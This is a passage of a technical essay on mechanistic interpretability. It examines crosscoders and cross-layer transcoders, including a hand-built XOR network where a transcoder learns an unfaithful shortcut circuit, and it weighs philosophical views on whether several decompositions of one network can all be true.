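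Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found a further distortion in which exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were harder to interpret. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to respond to more kinds of input to reduce the total error as much. Giving the crosscoder a small set of shared latents with a lower sparsity penalty made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. The researchers leave open whether the exclusive latents reflect differences in mechanism or only in representation. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, give a reason to be cautious about inferring a difference in mechanism. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the latents specific to one version recurred across seeds,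 but removing them affected the task no more specifically than removing a random control of the same size.

These results also cast doubt on the pre/post-MLP crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that its latents fell into three clear groups: those only in the MLP's input, those only in its output, and those in both. They interpreted the output-only group as newly computed features. One of these fired on words for uniqueness and drew its input from latents for particular words such as "special". But they used the same summed penalty, which Minder and colleagues found was largely responsible for the equally clear groups in their own comparison. An "output-only" latent may therefore represent something already weakly present in the MLP's input.

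### The cross-layer transcoder

The strictly causal version is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million latents. A latent reads the residual stream x^l at its own layer and has a decoder for the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

z^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

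ŷ^l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} z^k

The loss adds up the squared errors over all the MLPs. The penalty on an active latent is λ tanh(c‖D_i‖z_i), where D_i is all of the latent's decoder directions joined into one vector and c is a constant.

CLTs were designed to simplify circuits. When several consecutive MLPs strengthen the same feature, per-layer transcoders need a new latent at each one, so the circuit contains long chains of near-duplicates. A CLT can replace a chain with one latent that writes to all of those layers. However, a chain can arise in two ways, and the same CLT latent describes both.

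Suppose layer 1 writes a direction u with strength ReLU(x). In network A, layer 2 reads x directly and also writes u with strength ReLU(x). In network B, layer 2 reads the u that layer 1 wrote and writes the same amount again. If x is 1, both networks end up with u at strength 2, and one CLT latent with two decoders reproduces either of them. If a researcher removes layer 1's output, layer 2 still writes 1 in network A but writes 0 in network B. The CLT predicts that layer 2 writes 1 in both cases.

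The CLT correctly describes network A, where two layers work in parallel, but not network B, where the second layer depends on the first. Lindsey and colleagues had warned that a simplified causal description like this probably differs from how the model actually works. Many researchers would consider the error in network B acceptable in exchange for a shorter circuit, since the second layer only repeats the first layer's output.

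Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting a CLT for all the MLPs. On a varied set of prompts, the replacement model with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original about 50% of the time. This excludes tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with a probability of at least 80%. For a single prompt, they add the error corrections and freeze the steps described earlier so that the replacement model matches the original exactly, but they stress that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanisms.

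They therefore changed latents' contributions in the original model and checked whether later latents and the output responded as the circuit predicted. The responses mostly matched the predictions. This is good evidence about what happens after the layers where they intervened. It is weaker evidence about those layers themselves, because the method fixes the MLP outputs there at their old values plus the latent's own contributions. The experiment therefore can't detect whether one of those MLPs depends on an earlier one.

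### A network whose second step disappears

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, shows that a CLT can remove a step that does much more than repeat the one before it. This is the study behind the two-step network mentioned earlier. The researchers set the network's weights by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

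e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It is 1 only if both pairs differ. Every input, intermediate result and output has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

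A CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight live latents in the first layer and none in the second. It had learned a lookup table. Four of the eight latents each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and they write both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four correct the intermediate results when one of the pairs is equal. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

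Anyone using the CLT would conclude that the answer comes straight from the inputs, when the network computes it from the intermediate results. Olah's argument about sorting programs, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, suggested that matching the residual stream after each layer might make a replacement follow the network's order of computation. This CLT matches the residual stream after both layers and still gets the order wrong, because its encoders don't have to read the state that the first layer produced.

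The lookup table needs one latent for each true combination, because no single latent can compute XOR. Before thresholding, a latent's value is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so its values at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If it fires on both of the first two, it must also fire on at least one of the other two, where XOR is false.

With ten pairs instead of two, the network would need 21 neurons, while the table would need 1,024 latents for the true combinations alone. The study acknowledges that shortcuts of this kind may be impractical in larger settings. But only one of those 1,024 latents would be active at a time, and the sparsity penalty doesn't count inactive latents. The limit on the shortcut is therefore the size of the dictionary, and CLTs for language models have hundreds of thousands or millions of latents.

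### Why a latent can write to more layers almost for free

On an input that makes the answer true, the real network has three active neurons, while the CLT has one active latent. The CLT doesn't need two more active latents because it gives that one a second decoder, which adds very little to the training loss.

One latent with several decoders gets a smaller sparsity penalty than several separate latents, partly because the decoders are joined before their length is measured. Four decoder directions of length 1 have a joined length of 2, while four separate latents would have a total length of 4. The tanh reduces the penalty even more because it levels off. If c‖D_i‖z_i is 2 for a latent with one decoder, the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.964. Three more decoders of the same length double the joined length and raise the penalty to tanh(4), or 0.999, whereas three separate latents at later layers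 would add 2.89. In a TopK CLT, the extra decoders add no penalty, because training only limits the number of active latents.

The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, which would remove the advantage of joining them. This probably wouldn't help much as long as the tanh stays, because the same latent with four decoders would have a penalty of tanh(8), which is still only about 1. A reader who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active latents were spread over the layers. Letting each latent write only to the next few layers, perhaps five, looks more promising, since it would rule out the longest shortcuts and training would take less compute. It would still allow short ones, including the one in the XOR network.

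Training does not favor this shortcut in a per-layer transcoder. Its second-layer latents could also have read a, b, c and d directly, because the residual stream still carries them. But a true answer requires one active second-layer latent either way, so the shortcut would not reduce the number of active latents. Per-layer transcoders kept the two steps apart in this network for that reason, but training could still give them false latents of other kinds.

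### Do CLTs skip steps in real language models?

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with about 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though the researchers had trained all the layers together to make the comparison fair.

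A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that skips steps would be expected to have fewer active latents in later layers, but so would one that works as intended. When several layers strengthen the same feature, a CLT should represent it once, at the earliest layer. Later layers then have fewer active latents even if no step was skipped. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to look for skipped steps, but it isn't enough to identify one.

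In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured how much latents at each depth contributed to the model's top prediction. The total grew steadily from layer to layer with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. It seems unlikely that a 26-layer model does almost everything relevant in its first two layers and only repeats it afterwards, so this is somewhat stronger evidence. However, different teams trained the two dictionaries with different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

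A bias towards early layers also matters for representational claims. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used CLTs to argue that multilingual models form a shared, language-independent space in their middle layers. The bias could affect where that space seems to begin, though it wouldn't by itself create a cluster of shared latents in the middle layers.

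In their most detailed case, the researchers studied why Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence, which the model has memorised. In the per-layer transcoders, some late latents promote forms of "sell", and others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. Together these suggest that the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction. In the CLT's circuit, the latents for "sell" connected almost directly to latents in the first two layers that mostly identify single tokens, which suggests pure memorisation.

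Several observations support the interpretation of the verb latents. They fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new texts that contained lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control texts. Steering them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". Steering had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so the latents aren't specific to the memorised text.

The steering result shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not that the MLP at that layer computes the direction from the list of verbs, or that reciting the licence depends on that step. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT's account might be correct in this case and the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They could test this in the original model by removing the part of the MLP's output that lies along the verb direction while the model recites the licence. If "sell" became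 much less likely, the CLT's circuit would be missing something the model uses.

### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

The reader suggested testing this network on values other than 1 and −1 because he thinks unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange, who co-wrote the study, considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than good predictions, since different circuits can give the same outputs on unfamiliar inputs too.

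The XOR network itself supports the reply. Consider a lookup latent that computes

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

At a = 0.8, b = −0.8, c = 1 and d = −1, the network has e = 0.6 and g = 1, so its answer is 0.6. The latent also gives 1.6 + 2 − 3 = 0.6. Four latents of this kind, one for each true combination, reproduce the network's final answer for every input between −1 and 1. The suggested test could therefore fail to expose the missing step unless it included inputs outside that range. The trained CLT has its own weights and thresholds, though, and might match the network less closely than these four latents do.

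An intervention shows that the lookup latent does not compute the answer the way the network does. If a researcher switches off neuron e when a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network's answer drops from 1 to 0, but the latent still gives 1 because it reads only the original inputs. People often want an explanation so that they can intervene, for example to disable one ability without harming another. Someone who cares only about predictions could accept this test as long as the predictions include the results of changing the network, which would leave little to disagree about.

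### Effects that depend on the transcoder

Even a successful intervention with a CLT latent may reveal more about the CLT than about the model. A 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Latents for a possible rhyme word were active at the line break, before the model wrote the line, and changing them there changed the line's last word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026) tried a similar intervention on four small open models with publicly available CLTs, suppressing latents for the expected rhyme and injecting a latent for another.

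In the main experiment, intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of the models. The intervention worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and the strength of its effect varied greatly. Where Jacopin tried two rhymes with the same model and CLT, the table gives the stronger result.

| Model | Source and size of the CLT | Highest probability of the injected word | Increase over its usual probability |
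|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 latents | 0.48 | 9,974,880 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 latents | 0.85 | 806,260 times |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | 0.009 | 33,860 times |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | 0.0000045 | 157 times |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | 0.0000018 | 16 times |

Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. The design can't fully separate the two, because every mntss CLT was for Gemma or Llama and every BlueLightAI CLT was for Qwen. The two rows for Qwen3 0.6B are more informative because they use the same model, yet their results differ by a factor of 2,000 in probability. But they involve different rhymes, and much of that gap may come from the choice of latent. With the smaller CLT, replacing one injected latent with another changed the increase in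 probability from 3.5 times to 33,860 times. The experiment clearly shows that a weak effect can come from the CLT or the choice of latent, but it is less clear how much the models contribute.

At the position where the interventions worked, the encoders of the suppressed and injected latents were all inactive, so Jacopin was adding and subtracting decoder directions. This shows how the model responds to those directions, but not whether it computes anything that the latents' encoders describe.

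To test without a CLT whether Gemma plans its rhyme at the line break, Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state there with the state from a nearly identical poem whose previous line ended on a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. This rules out the explanation that the CLT lacked the right latents, but it covers only one small model, and larger models may still plan their rhymes at the line break.

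### What a latent missing from a CLT shows

If a per-layer transcoder has a latent at layer 22 and the CLT seems to have none, the researcher should first check that the search covered every decoder that writes to layer 22, including those of latents from earlier layers. In Jacopin's comparison on Llama, the CLT appeared to have almost no effect when he ranked its latents by their decoders at their own layer. When he ranked them by their strongest decoder at any layer, the injected word's probability rose by about 0.9, nearly as much as with a per-layer transcoder.

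If an earlier CLT latent does write the same direction at layer 22 and fires on the same inputs, the CLT captures the information but attributes it to an earlier layer. That may be a fair summary of several MLPs working in parallel, or it may skip a step, and the CLT's weights look the same in both cases. A researcher can tell these cases apart by hiding the earlier layers' contributions from the MLP at layer 22, without removing them from the residual stream, and checking whether that MLP still writes the direction. If it does, the layers work in parallel. If it stops, the MLP depends on something that earlier layers computed. If it depends on the same direction, the MLP is only amplifying it, and merging the layers loses little. If it depends on a different direction, as e and g differ from i in the XOR network, the CLT has skipped a step.

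If no CLT latent writes the direction, the CLT may have missed something that the MLP writes, or the per-layer latent may be false. Checking the MLP's real output can usually settle this, because if the per-layer latent is real, the direction should be present in that output on the inputs where the latent fires.

An SAE latent with no counterpart in a CLT is weaker evidence of a skipped step, because an SAE on the residual stream also has latents for everything that passes through unchanged. In the XOR network, an SAE trained after the first layer could well have latents for e, f, g and h, and the CLT's lookup latents wouldn't match them one for one. The SAE would correctly show that the residual stream contains these intermediate results. The CLT reproduces them too, so the two dictionaries agree about what the network represents there, and the CLT is wrong only about whether the second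 layer uses them.

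## Can several decompositions of one network all be true?

When two dictionaries conflict over whether one layer depends on another, researchers can test which is right. Other disagreements seem impossible to settle by experiment. Two transcoders with the same loss can have mostly different latents, and an SAE for the same MLP can have latents that differ from both. People who accept all the same measurements may still disagree about what an unmatched latent means, because they disagree about what a decomposition is for. The word "feature" adds to the confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that it can refer to a neuron, a direction, an SAE latent or a node in a circuit, and that this ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

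Philosophers of science have argued about similar cases for decades. Their main positions give different verdicts on a latent that appears in only one dictionary:

| Position | What makes a decomposition good | What an unmatched latent means |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | It lists the units that the network really has | If the mismatch survives careful measurement, at least one dictionary is wrong |
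| Instrumentalism | It helps people predict or control the model | Nothing, unless it makes one dictionary more useful |
| Pluralism | It suits the question that a researcher is asking | The two dictionaries may suit different questions |
| Perspectivism | It resembles the network in the respects that matter to its users | One method picks out something that another doesn't |

### Realism, instrumentalism and pluralism

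*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm. It connects this view with causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two give matching results. If a semicolon latent in one dictionary had no match in the other, a realist would look for a mistake in one of the dictionaries. This can be right, as in the language model with known units, where an error in the SAE caused the mismatch.

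But causal abstraction doesn't guarantee that a network implements only one algorithm. The small network described by Geiger and colleagues compares its inputs in two steps, but it also implements a one-step algorithm that goes straight from the four inputs to the answer, provided that nobody uses that algorithm to predict the effects of intervening on the intermediate steps. Both descriptions are true, since the shorter one leaves out the intermediate steps without contradicting them. A realist who wants a single decomposition therefore needs an extra premise about which level of detail is right.

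An instrumentalist avoids that premise by judging dictionaries on concrete tasks, but the best dictionary depends on the task. In Pythia 160M, for example, the transcoder's latents were easier to describe, but the SAE did less damage to the model's predictions. If the task is to control the model, an instrumentalist has to run the same interventions as a realist, though the two would still disagree about some of the results. Jacopin could change a rhyme with latents whose encoders never fired, which is good enough for an instrumentalist but doesn't convince a realist that the model uses those latents as units.

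*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends pluralism and objects to the search for the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues think feature splitting looks like a failure mainly to people who expect a single correct level of detail. One broad latent for base64 might suit an engineer who wants to detect encoded text, while the three narrower latents might suit someone studying how the model predicts the next character.

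They also recommend the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern that carries the information, and its content, what the information is about. A low cosine similarity between two latents' decoder vectors shows that the latents have different vehicles, but they may still have the same content.

Two transcoders of the same size, trained on the same MLP with different seeds, describe it at the same level of detail, so levels can't explain mismatches between them. A view that the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty calls pluralism about packaging fits these cases better. *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs* summarises it as the view that things can come in different packages even at one level, and that the right package depends on the purpose. This accounts for dictionaries that divide the same subspace differently, but not for a latent for something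 the network doesn't contain, because that latent doesn't repackage the same contents.

### Does a dictionary's success show that it is true?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if the entities in it are real. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives causes step by step, but it fails because there is no aether. Nobody can check a latent's reality just by looking, so they defend their requirement with the no-miracles argument, which philosophers usually use to defend realism about science:

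1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new phenomena.
2. This success would be miraculous if the theories were far from the truth.
3. It is more reasonable to believe that our best theories are approximately true, and that the things they describe exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to neural networks and then to explanations of them. Networks make good predictions about new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. A network therefore contains what they call an ur-explanation, an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of what it has learned. Suppose that a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the network's activations at every layer, and that those activations satisfy Harding's conditions for representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the explanation probably approximates the ur-explanation, because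 it would be a great coincidence if such explanations were routinely wrong.

The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network is a counterexample. It reproduces the activations after both layers on every permitted input. The network's intermediate results also meet Harding's conditions, since they carry information about the inputs, the second layer uses them, and setting them wrongly makes the network err. Yet the cross-layer transcoder gets the order of the computation wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly answer that one hand-built network doesn't show that this happens routinely. But training favoured the lookup table because it needed fewer active latents, so we can explain its success without supposing that it is true or that it succeeded by coincidence.

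How much we should trust a dictionary that passes the layer-by-layer test depends on how often unfaithful dictionaries pass it too. Suppose that 5% of the dictionaries that training might produce are faithful, meaning that they follow the network's real steps, and that all of these pass, along with 20% of the others. Then only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, of the dictionaries that pass are faithful. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

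If only one list of units is right, and nine SAEs trained with different seeds produce nine different lists, at most one list is completely right, even though all nine SAEs reconstruct the activations well. Good reconstruction can then be evidence only for what the SAEs have in common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest looking for what stays the same when conditions change, and then reconsidering which objects the explanation should be about. If the latents change with the seed but the subspaces recur, a realist has more reason to believe in the subspaces.

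The no-miracles argument becomes more convincing if "success" includes predictions that training didn't reward. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about features. At the fourth level, replacing an activation with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. At the sixth, the account predicts how changes that nobody used to fit it affect the network's internals and behaviour. A dictionary that repeatedly succeeded at the sixth level would be hard to dismiss. The cross-layer transcoder fails at this level because it wrongly predicts what happens when a researcher switches off neuron e.

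Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument supports only the existence of structure, not a single way to describe it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and minimal size. For example, if either of two identical neurons is enough to produce the answer, a minimal circuit could include either one alone, and there is no good reason to prefer one of them. A realist can say that the full explanation includes both neurons. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a particular reader depends on that reader's goals and the precision they need, so even on their view one network could have several good explanations.

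### Perspectives on one object

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, the philosopher Ronald Giere compared scientific models to human vision, which depends on both the world and the eye. One of his examples is brain imaging. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, and a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Both images are of a real brain, but each also depends on what the scanner can detect. Giere thought scientists should claim only that a model resembles its target in the respects they care about, because no model fits the world perfectly in every respect. Massimi (2012), in *Scientific perspectivism*, describes Giere's view as a middle way between a God's-eye knowledge of nature and relativism.

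An SAE and a transcoder give partial descriptions of the same MLP. The SAE describes the MLP's output, and the transcoder describes how that output depends on the input. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, argues that such cases don't support any controversial form of perspectivism. The Mercator map projection shows the shapes of continents well and their relative sizes badly, while the Peters projection does the reverse. We can judge the maps only because the continents have shapes and sizes that don't depend on any map. Perspectivism becomes controversial if someone adds that we can't know facts that are independent of perspective, or that there are none. Neither claim follows from our models being partial, because a partial description can still be true.

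Chakravartty's objection is stronger for neural networks than for most of science. Researchers know every weight and can calculate every activation, so they have a complete description that doesn't depend on any dictionary, though not a short one that people can understand. If the SAE's latents add up to y and the transcoder correctly predicts how y changes with x, these are two ordinary facts about one MLP.

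Giere's view is more convincing where the instrument contributes to what it shows. Chakravartty's example is an electron microscope, which blurs anything smaller than its resolution. A dictionary's size, sparsity penalty and random seed affect its latents in a similar way. Researchers can measure this effect by training more dictionaries. If a latent disappears with a new seed, it was partly a product of the training run, and calling it a perspective on the network would be an overstatement.

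### Complementary and inconsistent models

Perspectivism also has to deal with models that seem to contradict each other. Critics argue that it either is redundant or leaves us with incompatible models of the same thing, a dilemma summarised in the University of Oxford talk abstract *Perspectival models in contemporary high-energy physics*. Chakravartty's maps illustrate the redundant case. Margaret Morrison's 2011 article *One Phenomenon, Many Models* concerns the difference between the two cases.

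Morrison thought that having several models of turbulence was mostly unproblematic because they complement each other, but that having several models of the atomic nucleus was a problem. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a fluid whose protons and neutrons interact strongly with their neighbours, and it accounts well for fission. The shell model treats each particle as moving almost independently on its own energy level, and it explains why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are unusually stable. Physicists use both models, but they describe the nucleus in conflicting ways. We can't resolve the conflict by saying that each model selects some aspects of the nucleus, because they describe the same aspect differently.

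An SAE on the MLP output and a transcoder are usually like the turbulence models. For example, where one ReLU partly cancels another, anyone who knows the MLP's weights can explain why the transcoder has two latents and the SAE has one. Sandra Mitchell, another perspectivist, thinks scientists gain knowledge by integrating partial models in this way.

The nuclear case is closer to a dispute between two transcoders whose users claim that each lists all the steps of the same MLP. Those claims can't both be true. The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders' descriptions of the XOR network also conflict directly over whether the second layer uses the results of the first. However, researchers can cut a connection inside a neural network and see what happens, which is much harder to do inside a nucleus. Inconsistencies between dictionaries therefore remain more often because nobody has tested them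 yet than because they can't be resolved.

Some pluralists would accept the inconsistency. In a review of Stéphanie Ruphy's *Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered*, Massimi describes a "pluralist stance" on which a phenomenon may need several accounts that can't be combined without losing content and may even contradict each other. Ruphy defends a pluralism in which the accounts stay compatible. Her version seems the better default for neural networks, because all the accounts must fit the same known weights.

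Massimi's own solution, in *Perspectival Modeling* (2018), is to treat certain models as mainly exploratory. Physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider use many seemingly incompatible models to investigate what might exist, and she thinks this variety helps the search for what does exist. Researchers could use dictionaries this way too. If one transcoder has a latent for a two-word phrase and another doesn't, a researcher can treat the latent as a suggestion about where to intervene. Hu and colleagues likewise want researchers to treat the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis. They mention a finding from the prefrontal cortex, where scientists could still decode information about a task after excluding all the neurons that individually responded to it. A scientist who assumed that single neurons were the right units would have missed this.

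### Animals and attributes

An example from the interpretability community makes it harder to hold the realist view that each layer has one correct list of units, which we haven't found yet. Suppose a language model represents a thousand animals and has directions for fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a combination of attribute directions, so all thousand lie in a fifty-dimensional space. Some circuits use the animal directions to look up facts about particular animals. Others use the attribute directions. One might connect furry animals with allergies, and another might use the same size direction for animals, houses and economies.

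A version with two attributes and three animals shows the problem. Write each animal as (size, furriness):

- bear: (0.8, 0.6)
- whale: (0.8, −0.6)
- mouse: (−0.8, 0.6)

One neuron stores a fact about bears and computes ReLU(0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness − 0.5), so it fires only when the weighted sum of size and furriness is above 0.5. That sum is 1 for a bear, 0.28 for a whale and −0.28 for a mouse, so the neuron fires only on bears. Another neuron, related to allergies, computes ReLU(furriness), so it fires on bears and mice.

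| Neuron | Connections from animal latents | Connections from attribute latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bear fact | bear 1, whale 0.28, mouse −0.28 | size 0.8, furriness 0.6 |
| Allergy | bear 0.6, whale −0.6, mouse 0.6 | furriness 1 |

Animal latents make the bear neuron easy to understand, because only the bear latent can turn it on, while attribute latents do the same for the allergy neuron. In the full example, an allergy circuit would have connections from a thousand animal latents, and a bear circuit would have connections from fifty attribute latents.

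Putting both kinds of latent in one dictionary doesn't help. The animal latents add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute latents. Using both at full strength would give twice the activation. If we halve them all, the total is right, but the bear neuron gets half its input from the bear latent and half from the attribute latents. Both neurons are then harder to understand than necessary.

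An SAE trained on these activations would favour animal latents, because it can represent a bear with one latent at activation 1 instead of two attribute latents with a total activation of 1.4. A transcoder has more freedom, because its encoder directions don't have to reconstruct x. It can have one latent that reads the bear direction and another that reads furriness, just as the MLP does. The furriness latent's encoder has a cosine of at most 0.6 with any animal direction, so at a threshold of 0.7 it has no match in the SAE, even though both dictionaries do what they were trained to do.

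Some readers objected that if the model's elephant direction is only a sum of attributes, the model has no real concept of an elephant, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. If further training gave each animal a new attribute, such as its score in Scrabble, new circuits might read a slightly different elephant direction from the old ones. The example's author replied that an interpretability tool should then show two related directions, and that ordinary models could change in the same way. Calling the attributes the basic units doesn't make the elephant circuits easier to find, just as calling the neurons the basic units wouldn't.

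I think the example refutes the premise that a layer must have one list of units that add up to its activations, but it doesn't refute realism. A realist can locate the units in the computation instead. The bear neuron reads the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the allergy neuron reads (0, 1), whichever dictionary anyone trains. The realist can list both, because the list now contains the variables that circuits use, which don't have to sum to the activations. *Models of the Nucleus* argues similarly in physics that experiments can support claims about the nucleus's processes, but that claims about what kind of thing the nucleus is need extra assumptions that experiments alone can't support.

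Under this version of realism, even a perfect SAE may not list the variables that circuits use. It is unclear how often real models work like the example. Its author guesses that the situation is common, because separate circuits have little reason to share a set of directions.

### Does every mechanism have units?

Locating the units in the computation still assumes that the computation has units. The "strong feature hypothesis" is that everything a network computes breaks down into directions, each representing something people can understand on its own. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but a researcher who works on SAEs has argued that the strong claim is probably false.

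A direction can have a clear function but no meaning that anyone could recognise from text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. If a network had a similar direction, a researcher who looked at the texts that activated it most might mistake it for noise.

A deeper reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player might store an explicit rule for how knights move and look it up when needed. But something has to apply the rule, and if that took another stored rule, the explanation would never end. At some point the system must simply behave in the right way. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a long search through possible continuations. Its choice is represented somewhere, but the reason for it may not be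 represented in any single place.

If part of a language model works like this, a transcoder will still produce latents for it, because training rewards the transcoder for approximating whatever the MLP does. Those latents may even be easy to label. If two methods' latents then failed to match, that would show only that the methods had divided something with no natural parts in different ways, and neither set would be the right one. This would help explain why so many latents change with the random seed, though incomplete training could also explain it.

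The argument is weaker for a single MLP than for a whole model. An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so its computation has parts, even if people can't easily understand them. Tacit knowledge is more likely to be a problem for behaviour that depends on many layers, and is a good reason to doubt that a complete catalogue of labelled latents would explain such behaviour, because the catalogue might leave out how the latents work together.

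### What pluralism can't excuse

Even if different aims justify different decompositions, some dictionaries may suit no aim. Williams and colleagues want decompositions to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a dictionary can fail at any of these. They also think philosophy can help researchers separate real empirical obstacles from problems that come only from their assumptions about what an explanation should look like.

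Feature splitting may be a problem of the latter kind, but the missing step in the XOR network isn't. A description that goes straight from the inputs to the answer is true if it makes no claim about what happens in between. The cross-layer transcoder's circuit does make such a claim, and the result of switching off neuron e contradicts it, regardless of anyone's aims.

The circuit is still a useful summary of how the answers depend on the inputs, but that is a weaker claim than saying it is the model's mechanism, and its defender has to give up the stronger claim. Someone who presents a circuit as the mechanism, then calls it one perspective among many when an intervention doesn't have the predicted effect, has changed the claim without admitting it.

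Other claims can fail by their own standards. If someone recommends an SAE as an accurate description of a layer's activations and its error doubles on legal documents, it doesn't describe the layer accurately on those documents, however well the transcoder does. If someone recommends a latent only for steering the model and it doesn't do that, an instrumentalist has no reason to keep it.
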